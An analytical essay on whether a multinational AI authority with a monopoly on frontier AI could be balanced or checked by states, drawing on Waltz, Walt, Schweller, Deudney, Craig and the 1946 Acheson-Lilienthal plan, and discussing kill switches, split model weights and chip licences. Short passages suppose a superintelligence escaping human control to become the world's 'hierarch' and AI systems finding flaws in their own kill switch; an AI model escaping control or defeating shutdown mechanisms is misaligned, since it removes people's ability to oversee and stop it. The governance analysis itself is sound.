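The third premise is that a large enough intelligence explosion would quickly turn AGI into superintelligence. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reply that progress may be continuous, so that no single step gives a decisive advantage. They argue that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival that had only today's systems, but not one whose systems were slightly behind. This is a good reply about a race between the United States and China, but it is much weaker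 when applied to the authority, because the training limit would stop its members from following closely, and a wide gap could open even if progress were smooth.

Forethought argues that superintelligence would give the project a decisive strategic advantage "unless quickly checked by other actors". It says the project could, for example, automate more than 99% of the economy, rapidly build an army, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, or manoeuvre governments into doing what it wants. The project could also use sabotage, persuasion or force to stop anyone else from developing superintelligence.

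Forethought admits that this is speculative, and its examples are not equally plausible. Persuasion might need little more than software, while an army needs factories, materials and time. Disarming a nuclear power could be harder still. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon's view that states could protect their arsenals with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. The qualifier "unless quickly checked" also limits the argument to what happens after states have failed to rebalance, leaving open whether they would fail.

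If every premise holds, at some point the project controls what happens next in the world. It could hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to.

### Why a consortium would be harder to check

Forethought thinks a private company is the least likely kind of organisation to gain such a lead, because its own government has far more hard power and can monitor it or take it over. A national project has no government above it, but other countries could threaten war, or withhold essential parts of the chip industry, until it gave them access to its model weights. Forethought thinks such threats are somewhat less likely to restore a balance against a consortium of governments, because a consortium would have more hard power, could include the whole semiconductor supply chain and would leave fewer potential adversaries outside.

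This is awkward for anyone who supports the authority as a protection against domination, because each important country that joins the project leaves one fewer that could oppose it from outside.

Forethought still prefers a multilateral project, because one government can resist another that turns authoritarian. A footnote in its note gives a very simplified model. If each leader has a 20% chance of wanting to make the project autocratic, and four would have to act together, the chance that all four want to is 0.2^4, or 0.16%. The calculation treats the leaders as independent, which is doubtful. Democracy failed in many countries at once in the 1930s, and a persuasive AI could influence all four governments.

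How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can stop a project after it becomes autocratic. Suppose, for illustration, that they could stop an autocratic national project two times in three but could never stop an autocratic consortium. The national project would then end in unchecked autocracy about 6.7% of the time. The consortium would be far safer if its risk were 0.16%, but more dangerous than the national project if shared causes raised that risk to 10%. The case for a consortium therefore depends on its members' governments not all becoming autocratic together.

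The claim about hard power also needs qualifying because it adds together armies that belong to different governments. In a similar case, the European Union's 27 members had a larger combined economy than the United States, but Brooks and Wohlforth did not count the EU as a counterweight because all 27 had to agree to any decision on defence. The authority could act more readily if it needed only two-thirds of the votes, but it could still hardly rely on the Japanese navy in a dispute with Japan.

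The three advantages Forethought describes are all advantages over outsiders. They would also help against one small dissenting member, but if the membership split, the dissenters would take some of the armies and chip factories with them. MacAskill's nine founders also wouldn't have the whole chip supply chain, because they don't include Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

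### From anarchy to hierarchy

Rendall and colleagues argue that a state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence could take international relations from anarchy to hierarchy. The authority could do the same if it gained such an advantage. Wohlforth already regarded the American-led world as hierarchical in fact, though anarchic in law, because power was so unequal. Other great powers could still defend themselves in that world, but they might be unable to under the hierarchy that Rendall and colleagues have in mind.

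The authority could then enforce agreements between its members, so France and Germany would have no reason to arm against each other. Both would still have Waltz's reason to fear the strongest power, but they would no longer have the means to act on it, and they would keep only as much independence as the authority allowed.

Rendall and colleagues add that if a superintelligence escaped human control, it might itself become the "hierarch". The authority's directors would then lose power along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues compare people trying to control such a system to small children trying to control an adult, and think the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. States that waited for proof of whether the directors or their AI had become the danger might miss that chance.

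Past hierarchies have decayed, often because rulers died, successors quarrelled or officials stopped believing in the founders' aims. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could remove these causes. An institution run by AI could store many digital copies of its aims and correct any errors in them. It could also restart an unaltered copy of an earlier system to ask how the aims applied to a new case. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, they concluded, it could pursue its aims for millions of years. This claim is about technical feasibility and assumes aligned AI. But if it is right, Waltz's prediction that a disrupted balance will one day return could no longer be relied on.

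### If the intelligence explosion is modest

Forethought says that how likely a project is to become a world government depends on the speed, scale and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Speed is how fast AI improves. Scale is how long the rapid improvement lasts, and so how capable the AI becomes. Concentration is how little the project depends on anyone outside it. Forethought says all three are unknown and claims only that nobody can rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated.

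Even if the step from AGI to superintelligence took ten years, the authority could still gain a decisive advantage, because the treaty would hold everyone else back while the authority advanced. States would have time to see what was happening, and no single moment would settle everything. But slow progress might make free riding worse, since in any given year a government could tell itself that the danger was not yet urgent.

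The argument is weakened more if AI levels off somewhat above human ability. The authority might then become very rich and useful without being able to disarm a nuclear state, which would rule out a decisive advantage and a full hierarchy. It might still be past Wohlforth's threshold for a while, but a leader that has stopped improving is easier to catch. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), AI leads already seem to erode much faster than advocates of racing assume. A treaty that banned copying might slow this erosion.

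If concentration were modest, the authority might have superintelligent software but still need other people's factories, power stations and ports to make much use of it. The governments controlling them could bargain, even as members of the consortium. The claim that a consortium is harder to check than a single country would then be true only while the main suppliers stayed loyal.

If all three are modest, only Wohlforth's argument remains. States could refuse many of the authority's demands, but each would hesitate to pay for a rival that others might build instead. Fear could overcome that hesitation even if the authority could never dominate the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* points out that foreign governments might consider preventing a threat to their sovereignty worth the risk of nuclear war, and they would have to decide before anyone knew how large the lead would become.

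## The view that most states would side with the authority

Many governments might choose to support the authority. Most have never had frontier AI, so the authority would take away nothing they already have, and it might offer them a good deal. This view differs from those of Waltz, who expects weaker states to resist a dominant power, and Wohlforth, who thinks they give up once it is far enough ahead. Both assume that governments would oppose the dominant power if they could.

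### Balancing against threats

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* (Walt, 1985), and later in *The Origins of Alliances*, that states ally against the state that threatens them most, which may not be the most powerful one. His theory explains why Western Europe and Japan stayed on the American side in the Cold War, even though the United States and its allies were together considerably stronger than the Soviet bloc. They feared the Soviet Union more because it was nearer, had a huge army suited to attack and seemed more aggressive.

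Walt judges how threatening a state is by its aggregate power, its proximity, its offensive capability and how aggressive its intentions appear. Aggregate power includes population and industry as well as weapons, so an authority with nothing but AI would at first have less of it than most of its founders. An authority that the United States had taken over would have more than anyone else.

Proximity matters because it is easier to attack a neighbour than a distant country. The authority would have no borders or territorial claims, and a government with a menacing neighbour, as Poland has in Russia, might well see it as a protector. But cyberattacks and propaganda are barely harder to carry out from far away, and distance from the authority's data centres would do little to protect a country whose tax office and power grid ran on its models.

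Offensive capability would be very hard to judge, as the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. The same AI can manage supply chains or coordinate a swarm of armed drones, and a model for discovering drugs can help someone design a pathogen. They think that armed forces could convert some civilian systems in hours rather than months. Inspectors could tell civilian from military uses only by examining algorithms and data that the owner wants to keep secret. A threat might therefore appear without any change in the data centres and products that members of the authority can see.

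Most governments would probably decide whether to side with the authority by judging its intentions. An authority that sold cheap medicines and kept its promises for five years would look friendly, and governments can be slow to revise such a judgement. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) recounts a dispute about the 1930s in which Robert Kaufman argued that Hitler had given ample warning, so the democracies' slow response counted against Walt's theory. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938, and that the democracies responded vigorously after German troops entered Prague in March 1939. If Walt is right, a state may need years to be sure that it is threatened. Britain survived the delay, during which Czechoslovakia lost its independence. *Unanswered Threats* (Schweller, 2004) adds that some states fail to recognise a danger or respond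 to it feebly, especially when their elites are divided.

Walt thinks balancing is far more common than bandwagoning, but he makes exceptions for weak states, states without credible allies, and wars whose outcome is already clear. A member that had closed its AI programme would be weak in AI capability, and if all members had kept to the treaty, there would be no other state with frontier AI to ally with. His theory therefore predicts little resistance while the authority seems harmless, and perhaps not much more once it seems threatening.

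The years after the Cold War fit the first half of that prediction. In *Soft Balancing in the Age of U.S. Primacy*, Paul (2005) observed that China, France, Russia, Germany and India had not built up arms or formed alliances against the United States in the traditional way, and that none of them feared for its existence as a sovereign state.

### Bandwagoning for profit

Schweller admires Walt's theory but thinks Walt tested it on too narrow a set of cases. Walt studied states that faced a serious external threat, but many states choose sides when nobody is threatening them, because they want something. Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losses and usually bandwagon to make gains. He believes bandwagoning is more common than Walt or Waltz allow, because balancing requires large sacrifices and bandwagoning rarely does.

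Before attacking the Dutch in 1672, Louis XIV offered rewards to almost every power that had opposed him. Charles II of England accepted £225,000 a year and the promise of territory around the Scheldt estuary. Sweden also changed sides, and several German princes took French subsidies.

The threat of exclusion can persuade states to take a side as effectively as payment can. In early 1945 Turkey wanted to remain neutral, but the Allies had decided that only countries that had entered the war by 1 March could attend the conference to organise the United Nations. Turkey declared war on Germany and Japan on 23 February.

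Governments may also join a side because they think it represents the future. Schweller says many poor countries were drawn to communism for this reason, and that the Soviet success with Sputnik won over more of them than military pressure could have. An authority whose AI had cured a major disease might have a similar appeal.

Schweller argues that states choose allies more on the basis of shared political goals than of power or threat. States satisfied with the existing order join its defenders even when those defenders are already the stronger side, while dissatisfied states join a rising challenger. Once the treaty was in force, the authority would be the existing order. A government that disliked the treaty's terms would want a challenger to join, but if the authority had a monopoly on frontier AI, no challenger would have it.

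The leader can still turn other states against it by attacking them. Schweller argues that the coalition that defeated Napoleon would never have formed if he had not attacked his own allies and neutral states. This fits with Wohlforth's explanation, which starts from French setbacks in Spain and Russia, because both countries had been French allies before Napoleon attacked them. An authority that did not attack its supporters might never face such a coalition.

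### The terms for states in good standing

The Forethought proposal relies on both rewards and exclusion. Outsiders stay in good standing if they keep to the training limit and launch no cyberattacks or other aggression against members. Besides a share of the profits and the pledge to respect their sovereignty, outsiders in good standing get cheap, restricted access to some of the project's models and the right to trade in products AI helped create. They are also promised a fair share of newly valuable resources. Members also get profits in proportion to their investment and the right to buy frontier chips.

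Countries in good standing would also divide the 10% of equity set aside for them, half of it equally and half by population. If 190 countries qualified, a country with Malawi's population of about 22 million would hold roughly 0.04% of the project. If the project were worth $10 trillion, that stake would be worth about $4 billion, around a third of Malawi's annual GDP. India's stake would be worth about $90 billion, but only a little over 2% of its GDP. The authority could therefore win over most states quite cheaply, although a counter-coalition would depend mainly on a few large ones.

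A country that broke the rules would lose AI-related trade. This penalty might be only a nuisance at first, but it would become much more serious as most goods and services came to use AI. The draft treaty names no court where a country that had lost its good standing could appeal.

Vaynman and Volpe describe a related idea, an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would follow one set of rules and impose stricter conditions on everyone else. Members might require watermarks or special hardware in military AI so that inspectors could distinguish it from civilian AI. Outsiders would have to adopt the same standards to obtain advanced military AI or security guarantees. The precedent is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members require safeguards from countries that buy their civilian nuclear technology.

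The cartel differs from the authority in how large a lead its strongest member would have. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at about the same time, and they say a cartel is possible only if a secret lead would be short and of limited value, because otherwise cheating would be too tempting. They also think AI spreads too easily for one dominant power to set and enforce the rules. The authority would be trying to create the kind of lead that they assume nobody will have. Their argument gives some reason to expect outsiders to accept conditions in return for technology, but it doesn't show that the strongest member would keep its side of the bargain.

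### How benefits could break up a coalition

Suppose that ten states would like to check the authority. Each receives benefits worth 2, which it loses if it joins a counter-coalition. The coalition needs six members to succeed, and if it succeeds each joiner gains 5. Let p be the chance of success, as a state sees it, if that state joins. Joining is worthwhile only if

5p > 2, so p > 40%

If the authority doubles the benefits, the state loses 4 by joining, and the condition becomes

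5p > 4, so p > 80%

Each government's estimate depends on what it expects the others to do. If all ten expect everyone to join the coalition, each gains by joining and the coalition forms, even after the benefits have doubled. If they all expect nobody to join, each does better by staying out, and the authority keeps the support of all ten even though they would prefer to remove it.

In between, a state that joins needs at least five of the other nine to join too. If those nine decide independently and are equally likely to join, each must be at least 46% likely to join for joining to make sense. Doubling the benefits raises that figure to about 63%. Governments that trust one another might be that likely to join, but rivals probably would not be.

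The authority could do better by giving more to fewer states. Doubling the benefits of all ten states would take another 20, and a coalition would still be possible. Raising the benefits of just five states from 2 to slightly above 5 would take a little over 15. Those five could never gain by joining, so the other five could not reach the six members a coalition needs. Louis XIV did something similar when he bought off England and Sweden, the two partners of the Dutch in the Triple Alliance.

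As with Wohlforth's threshold, much depends on how afraid the states are. If they valued success at 100 instead of 5, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 4%, and doubling the benefits would make little difference. Benefits therefore work well for keeping the support of governments with moderate grievances, but poorly for those that are very afraid.

### Restraint through institutions

John Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2001) gives a reason governments might not become that afraid. Ikenberry studied how the winners of great wars rebuilt international order, especially in 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won such a war can take whatever it wants for a few years. It can instead accept rules that limit how it treats other states, in return for their agreement to an order that will still favour it after its power declines. The weaker states get some protection and a say in decisions,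 so they have less need to oppose the leader.

Ikenberry argues that the rules reduce the "returns to power", meaning how far a state can turn a temporary advantage into a permanent one. A government can tolerate losing a dispute if it knows it can win a later one. He also stresses that the American political system was open. Allies could follow its debates and lobby its officials, which made American promises easier to believe. His argument helps explain why Germany and Japan did not arm against the United States after the Soviet collapse, although Layne had expected them to.

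MacAskill's two-thirds rule, divided model weights and shared kill switches are attempts at this kind of restraint. They might well reassure governments if AI proved only as important as electricity, because a country that lost one vote could recover. But superintelligence could make holding power far more valuable. If whoever controlled the authority for one year could keep control indefinitely, the rules would have to work every time.

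Openness would also be difficult. The Forethought proposal calls for very strong information security to stop outsiders from stealing the models. This would also make it harder for legislators, journalists and smaller members to find out what the authority was doing. The allies Ikenberry describes could read about American policy in the newspapers, but members of the authority might have to rely on a few officials with security clearance.

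### Votes, vetoes and delay

States can accept a dominant power's benefits and still obstruct it. Pape (2005), in *Soft Balancing against the United States*, uses the term soft balancing for efforts to delay or frustrate a dominant power through institutions, economic pressure and diplomacy, without directly challenging its military superiority. Before the Iraq war, France, Germany and Russia opposed a Security Council resolution to authorise the invasion. On 1 March 2003 Turkey's parliament failed to approve the use of Turkish territory by American ground troops, but the United States still invaded less than three weeks later.

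The weaker side did better in an older case. *Soft Balancing in the Americas*, by Friedman and Long, describes how Latin American states tried to end frequent American interventions by creating international norms against them. In 1936, the United States accepted a general rule of non-intervention, 38 years after the start of the period the study covers.

Some scholars doubt that soft balancing exists. In *Hard Times for Soft Balancing*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2005) compared it with four other explanations for its proponents' main cases, including the opposition to the Iraq war and Russian help for Iran's nuclear programme, and found no empirical support for it. This finding matters less for the authority than for the theory, since a German veto meant to please voters would stop a decision as well as one meant to preserve the balance of power. But the motive would affect how long the opposition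 lasted, because a government that objected for commercial reasons might stop objecting once it got a better contract.

Members would have more formal power inside the authority than Turkey or France had over the invasion of Iraq. If the treaty let any four founders block a major decision, the four chip-supply countries could together stop the authority from deploying a model or changing the limits on its values. They could also delay a decision while they asked for more testing, without giving up any benefits.

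Vetoes are much less useful against actions that do not need a two-thirds vote. Besides the ordinary decisions that the United States could make alone, these might include much of the work on new models, because the draft treaty does not define deployment. If deployment meant only release to customers, the authority could use an unreleased model to build a better one while members were still arguing about the first. Delay might then help the authority more than the weaker side, which normally benefits from having time to prepare.

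Governments also could not use their votes to punish the United States without its agreement, or to restrain directors who had stopped obeying the board. Pape thought that soft balancing could prepare the way for military balancing, and governments that had voted together for years would at least know which partners to trust. But France and Germany did not form an alliance against the United States after their dispute with it over Iraq. Governments with a say in the authority might likewise decide that they needed no other check on it.

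### If the benefits stopped

Walt warned that a state that allies with the dominant power has to trust "its continued benevolence". Members might give up their AI programmes in exchange for benefits, but ten years later the authority might no longer need them and could withdraw those benefits. This is a commitment problem, because the authority could not bind itself to refrain from using its future strength.

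One precedent is Italy, which entered the First World War against Austria in 1915 because the Allies had promised it territory, and received less than promised after the war. Another is the settlement at Tilsit in 1807, after Napoleon had defeated Russia and Prussia. He offered the Russian tsar an alliance and territorial gains, but took about a third of Prussia's territory and kept French troops in the country. Russia still had something to offer him, including a navy and help against Britain, while he already held Prussia by conquest.

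Supporters of the authority can reply that providing benefits might cost it very little. If AI made the world many times richer, the authority could easily honour a 10% equity share, and breaking a promise to one country would alarm the others. This argument is reasonable while the other countries can still act against the authority. Once they can't, its concern for its reputation would protect them only if its leaders cared about being trusted for its own sake.

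Karl Mueller, a political scientist writing in the same collection as Vaynman and Volpe, observes that promises of rewards, like threats, can lack credibility. He says they tend to work best when the benefits are continuous and depend on good behaviour, and when the agreement gives both sides little reason to break it. The Forethought terms make the benefits depend on the recipients' good behaviour, but the authority would have a comparable reason to behave well only while members could withhold something from it.

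Some benefits would also be easier to withdraw than others. The authority could cut off access to a model within seconds and cancel an equity payment with a vote. It would have more trouble recovering chips that a member had already installed, and it could not recall model weights that thousands of people had downloaded. The proposal mostly offers outsiders in good standing benefits that the authority could easily stop. A cautious government would try to bargain for benefits that are harder to withdraw before it sided with the authority.

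Withdrawing benefits would still be risky for the authority. In the example of the ten states, a country that has already lost its benefits gives up nothing by joining the coalition, so it would join for even a small chance of success unless it feared further punishment. An authority that understood this would keep providing benefits for as long as a coalition had a real chance. Once that chance had gone, but not before, the authority could withdraw benefits and members could do nothing about it.

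## The view that balance has to be built in at the founding

If the authority would keep its promises only while members could still hurt it, its founders should make sure that members never lose that ability. A fourth view holds that they must build this safeguard into the treaty and the machinery before the authority starts work, because a body with superior AI would have little reason to accept new limits later. On this view people have to design balances, much as the American founders did when they set a president, a congress and courts against one another, whereas Waltz expects balances to form whether or not anybody wants them.

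### Neither anarchy nor a world state

The political theorist Daniel Deudney argued for a designed balance on a global scale in *Bounding Power* (2007). As Craig explains in *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma*, the book starts from the destructiveness of weapons. Over the centuries states grew larger because small ones could no longer protect their people, and nuclear weapons have made even continent-sized states too small to do so. That seems to call for a world government, but governments also kill their own citizens, and nobody could escape a world state that became tyrannical.

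Deudney's alternative is "negarchy", an order in which the members restrain one another and nobody rules. National governments need armies partly because they have foreign enemies. A world government would have none, so its founders could deny it the means to oppress anyone.

Deudney recalls in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that early advocates of a world state proposed many checks and balances for it, but none seemed strong enough to rely on. He would avoid the problem by not creating such a powerful body. His nuclear union would forbid every actor to keep deployed nuclear weapons, and ideally no international organ would have more than minimal armed force. States could leave the union, and they would keep the ability to rebuild the warheads they dismantled. The rebuilding sites would be isolated, heavily defended, alike in every country and open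 to the other members' monitors. This arrangement would lengthen the time between deciding to use nuclear weapons and having any to use.

This theory supports the AI authority less than its advocates might hope. Deudney wants to avoid concentrating dangerous capability in one place, which would be the authority's purpose. He considers giving a single global guardian a monopoly on the world's remaining nuclear capability, but expects the nuclear states to resist this strenuously. In a faithful AI version of his union, nobody would run the most capable systems, and each member would keep the same dormant ability to build them. The right to leave would then matter in practice, because a departing state would keep that ability, just as a state leaving Deudney's union would keep the means to rearm. A member that left the authority might regain only the legal right to train a model.

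### The case for a real world government

Craig agrees that nuclear weapons and anarchy will eventually produce a catastrophe, but he thinks only a world state with a monopoly on the weapons of war can prevent it. A great power will disarm only if it is certain its rivals have too. A few hidden missiles could decide a war, so the body enforcing disarmament would have to be able to search everywhere and overpower any state it caught cheating. An organisation with those powers is a hierarchy, even if its constitution calls it something else. Without those powers, it would eventually face a nuclear power that refused to obey, leading to war or its own collapse.

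American military planners had reached much the same position in 1946. A top-secret memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Guidance as to the Military Implications of a United Nations Commission*, warned that even 99% effective inspection would be no guarantee. The memorandum called a world state the ultimate solution but "as yet apparently unattainable".

Craig also thinks that only the United States could build and police a liberal world order, and that Russia and China would therefore see the kind of body Deudney wants as American rule and stay out. This objection applies strongly to MacAskill's plan for the AI authority, because the authority would have an American majority.

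Craig is more convincing about why states would refuse to join a weak body than about what they could do if a strong one went wrong. He takes the danger of global tyranny seriously and wants people to find ways to prevent it, but an authority able to overpower any great power that cheated could also overpower one that resisted for good reasons. Deudney's approach has the opposite weakness. If a member can switch off the authority's data centres and has a secret AI project one year behind the authority's, it will take the lead by keeping them off for two years while its own project continues.

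How strong the authority must be therefore depends on how much cheating an AI treaty could tolerate. One hidden bomb can destroy a city, so the Joint Chiefs had reason to worry about the last 1%. A small hidden cluster of chips might achieve very little against an authority that was years ahead. If so, the founders could make the authority weaker than Craig's world state and still get most of what they wanted from it. But if a small cluster could automate AI research, they would face Craig's problem again.

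### The Atomic Development Authority

The most detailed plan for an international monopoly on a dangerous technology is *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946. Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, chaired the committee that commissioned it. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the consultants who wrote it, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The consultants proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the uranium, the plants that refined and separated it, and every reactor that could produce material for bombs. Governments and companies could do everything else, including running power reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the consultants considered unsuitable for weapons. They wanted to leave as much as possible in national and private hands so that security would not seem to require giving up too much.

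Any country that hosted a plant could send in soldiers and take it. The consultants did not think the Atomic Development Authority could prevent this by force, and they expected any United Nations guard to be little more than a token. They proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one nation seized those on its territory, others would have similar facilities on theirs. The countries that got the dangerous plants would be chosen on strategic grounds, and each host could then choose a site that suited its need for electricity.

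Suppose that the seizing state needs time *s* to make enough bombs to matter, that the others need time *r*, and that they start after a delay *d*. The seizing state's lead is then

lead = d + r − s

If everyone has similar plants, r equals s and the lead is only the delay. The consultants expected the delay to be short, because a seizure would be an unmistakable danger signal, and they put s at a year or more. The Joint Chiefs estimated that a great power starting from scratch would need five to seven years with foreign help and fifteen to twenty without it. If s is one year and the others take a month to react, the lead is one month with plants in every major country. Without them it is at least four years, and perhaps nineteen. (The longer estimates were badly wrong, as the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.)

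The year available for a response depended on engineering as well as geography. The Atomic Development Authority was to keep stockpiles as small as made economic sense, denature them where it could, and choose plant designs that made it hard to accumulate material for bombs. The plan required other governments only to notice a seizure and act within about a year, not to trust the host government or prevent the seizure.

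### Who would have had to go first

The finished system would have left no nation with a legal advantage in atomic weapons, but building it would have taken years. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* made control of raw materials the Atomic Development Authority's first major task, which would require access to other countries' uranium. The American bombs, the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and the laboratory at Los Alamos would stay where they were until dates that governments had yet to negotiate. The United States would disclose its knowledge in stages and could hold back research on weapons until late in the process. The report assured its American readers that if the plan broke down during the transition, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

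That reassurance would have alarmed Moscow. In Craig's account, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to mostly Western inspectors and stop its own atomic work while the United States still had its bombs. It would also have had to trust an organisation under strong American influence to eventually take those bombs away.

The version the financier Bernard Baruch presented to the United Nations in June 1946 was harsher. The United States would hand over nothing until inspection was complete. The Security Council would punish any country with an atomic project of its own, and no permanent member could veto the punishment. Stalin had such a project and knew the Americans knew about it, so accepting the plan would have invited action against his own country. Soviet diplomats proposed the reverse order, destroying existing bombs first and introducing controls afterwards. The Soviet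 Union abstained when the American plan came to a vote at the end of the year.

Washington wasn't willing to take much risk either. Craig writes that after the discovery of Soviet atomic espionage, Truman and his advisers could not tolerate the possibility of giving up the bomb and then learning that Moscow had secretly built one. Both governments faced a commitment problem, since each wanted proof that the other was disarmed before it gave up anything important.

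Craig thinks Stalin would have rejected even the milder plan. If Craig is right, the failure is good evidence about those two governments but not much evidence about whether spreading the plants would have worked, since nobody tried it. The failure does show that a plan can be unacceptable because of the years of transition it requires, even if its final arrangement is fair.

Those years might be harder still for an AI authority. The consultants told the United States that its monopoly could not last and that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, so they were asking it to give up something it would lose anyway. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow without a treaty would have much less reason to agree. Under MacAskill's plan, AGI could also arrive during the transition, so safeguards that waited for the final treaty might come too late. They would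 need to work before the first large training run.

### Data centres, kill switches and divided weights

Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding countries would host the data centres, as the members of the Atomic Development Authority would have hosted its plants, but half would be in the United States. If the other eight founders divided the rest equally, each would have about 6%. If Canada seized the data centres on its territory, the other founders would still have far more computing power. If the United States did the same, the other eight would have about as much computing power as it had, but they would need to run their data centres as a single system to match it. The arrangement therefore protects least against the United States, the member most able to capture the authority.

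Kill switches have a similar limitation. A host government can turn off a data centre on its own soil with a few soldiers and an electrician, and the authority probably could not stop it. But even if all eight smaller hosts did this, the American half could keep running. A remote switch that worked on every site would solve the problem, unless someone had disabled it. But the authority's staff would presumably maintain the switch, and its AI systems might be very good at finding flaws in it.

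Dividing the model weights means encrypting them and splitting the key among the founders. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method for this in 1979. With nine founders and a threshold of six, a computer picks a random curve whose equation has degree five, hides the key at the point where the curve crosses the vertical axis, and gives each founder a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any six founders can combine their points to work out the curve, recover the key and unlock the model. Five points reveal nothing about the key, so any four founders can block access by withholding theirs.

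This protects a stored model much better than a running one. A data centre has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy them. An authority that ran its models day and night would also rarely need to ask for the key again. To keep their power to refuse, the founders would need to make permission to run the models temporary, so that the machines stopped unless enough governments renewed it.

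### Guarantees in the chips

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe hardware that could help build in balance at the founding. A tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip would check what the chip was computing. It could prove to outsiders that the owner was keeping to an agreement, and in some versions it could refuse to run forbidden work. An international body would need to approve the design and monitor production. If the members badly distrusted one another, two blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the processors disagreed.

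They suggest several "balance of power guarantees" to stop any state from getting too far ahead. Governments could cap the size of training runs or total computing power. They could agree to share leading models in a form that other states could run privately and the developer could not take back. The authority could not withdraw this benefit, unlike most of those in the Forethought terms. Governments could also put all frontier development into a joint project, as MacAskill proposes.

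The most important guarantee for rebalancing is a mutual veto. Chips would need a regularly renewed operating licence, and each bloc could shut down much of the others' computing power by refusing to sign the renewal. Aarne and Petrie don't expect governments to do this often, but the threat would give states that had fallen behind some leverage to make the leaders slow down or share.

Whether this would help members against an international authority depends on who signs the licences for the authority's chips and how many signatures each chip needs. If a chip needs every member's signature, any member can stop it. If one signature from a list of members is enough, everyone on the list has to refuse at the same time. Aarne and Petrie recommend requiring only one signature, to protect users from a hostile government, but this would also let the authority keep its chips running with the support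 of a single member.

The hardware would be better at preventing cheating on a large scale than theft. Aarne and Petrie propose taking about one finished device in a thousand for thorough testing. If somebody has tampered with *n* devices, the chance of testing at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^n

The chance of testing at least one compromised device is 63% if there are a thousand and almost 100% if there are ten thousand, so a state would struggle to build a large secret cluster this way. But they point out that one compromised device might be enough to get a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of testing that device is 0.1%.

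They also worry that a state could find a flaw affecting huge numbers of devices and then refuse to sign the update that would fix it, while everyone else would still be bound by the rules. The authority would be well placed to do the same because it would have the best AI for finding flaws, but it could block the update only if it had a signature of its own or controlled a member that did.

A simple model in the same paper suggests that agreements of this kind could be stable. It assumes two rival blocs that each value winning an AI race about one and a half times as much as keeping the present balance. If breaking the agreement first gives a bloc no more than a 75% chance of winning, a 10% risk of catastrophe could be enough to keep both blocs in the agreement. This is somewhat reassuring about a treaty between the United States and China, but much less so about an authority with no rival,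 which might estimate its chance of winning at well above 75%.

### Many states with the power to stop it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a state that bids for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project by sabotage, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Aarne and Petrie describe their licence veto as a less explosive variant of this.

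A multi-sovereign version would turn the same threat on an international authority. The authority would hold most of the world's computing power at a few sites and could cut off any member that broke the rules. Its members would hold remote switches, which a minority of perhaps 30% could use together. As a last resort, a state with suitable missiles could destroy a site without anyone's approval, and could still do so if the authority took over its own voting system. The founders would choose sites far from cities so that a strike would kill few people. The Atomic Development Authority had nothing comparable.

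Setting the number of founders needed to stop the authority involves a trade-off. Suppose that in any year each of nine founders has a 10% chance of wanting to stop it for a bad reason, such as extortion. If one founder could do it alone, improper shutdowns would occur in about 61% of years. If three had to agree, the figure would fall to about 5%. But requiring three would also make it harder to stop the authority when the danger was real, because a government that had noticed the danger would have to convince two others.

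The calculation also assumes that governments decide independently. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, points out that theories of governance have always presumed that rulers and ruled are comparable in intelligence. Checks that work independently when the gap in intelligence is modest may fail together when it is very large. Nine governments might each have inspectors, courts and a parliamentary committee, but if all of them rely on explanations from the same AI, a tenth government would add very little protection.

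Putting the computing power at a few sites also reverses the 1946 approach. It makes the authority easier to watch and to strike, but it gives the host of the largest site much to seize. If that site were in Nevada, a missile strike on it would also be an attack on the United States. The design is most credible for sites in small countries or places no government controls, and least credible if the United States has captured the authority.

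### Uranium and model weights

If a government took uranium from a stockpile, inspectors could measure the loss, but copying a model leaves the original unchanged. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. Its theft might therefore produce no danger signal, and the delay *d* in the formula for the lead could last for months.

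Copying the weights would also help dissenters, because a member that obtained them, by agreement or by theft, would not have to repeat years of research. It would still need enough chips to run the model widely and to train its successor. Chips are the closer equivalent of the nuclear plants proposed in 1946, because they are bulky and a government cannot duplicate them. Spreading only the weights or only the chips would leave members with much less than the consultants intended.

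The year's warning is also hard to reproduce with AI. A government that seized a reactor would still have had to make the bombs, but one that seized a working data centre could start using the model the same day. The founders could imitate small, denatured stockpiles by keeping weights encrypted whenever possible and giving no single site enough chips to run a frontier model at scale. But the authority is supposed to stay at the frontier and supply the world with AI, and both require large data centres that run constantly.

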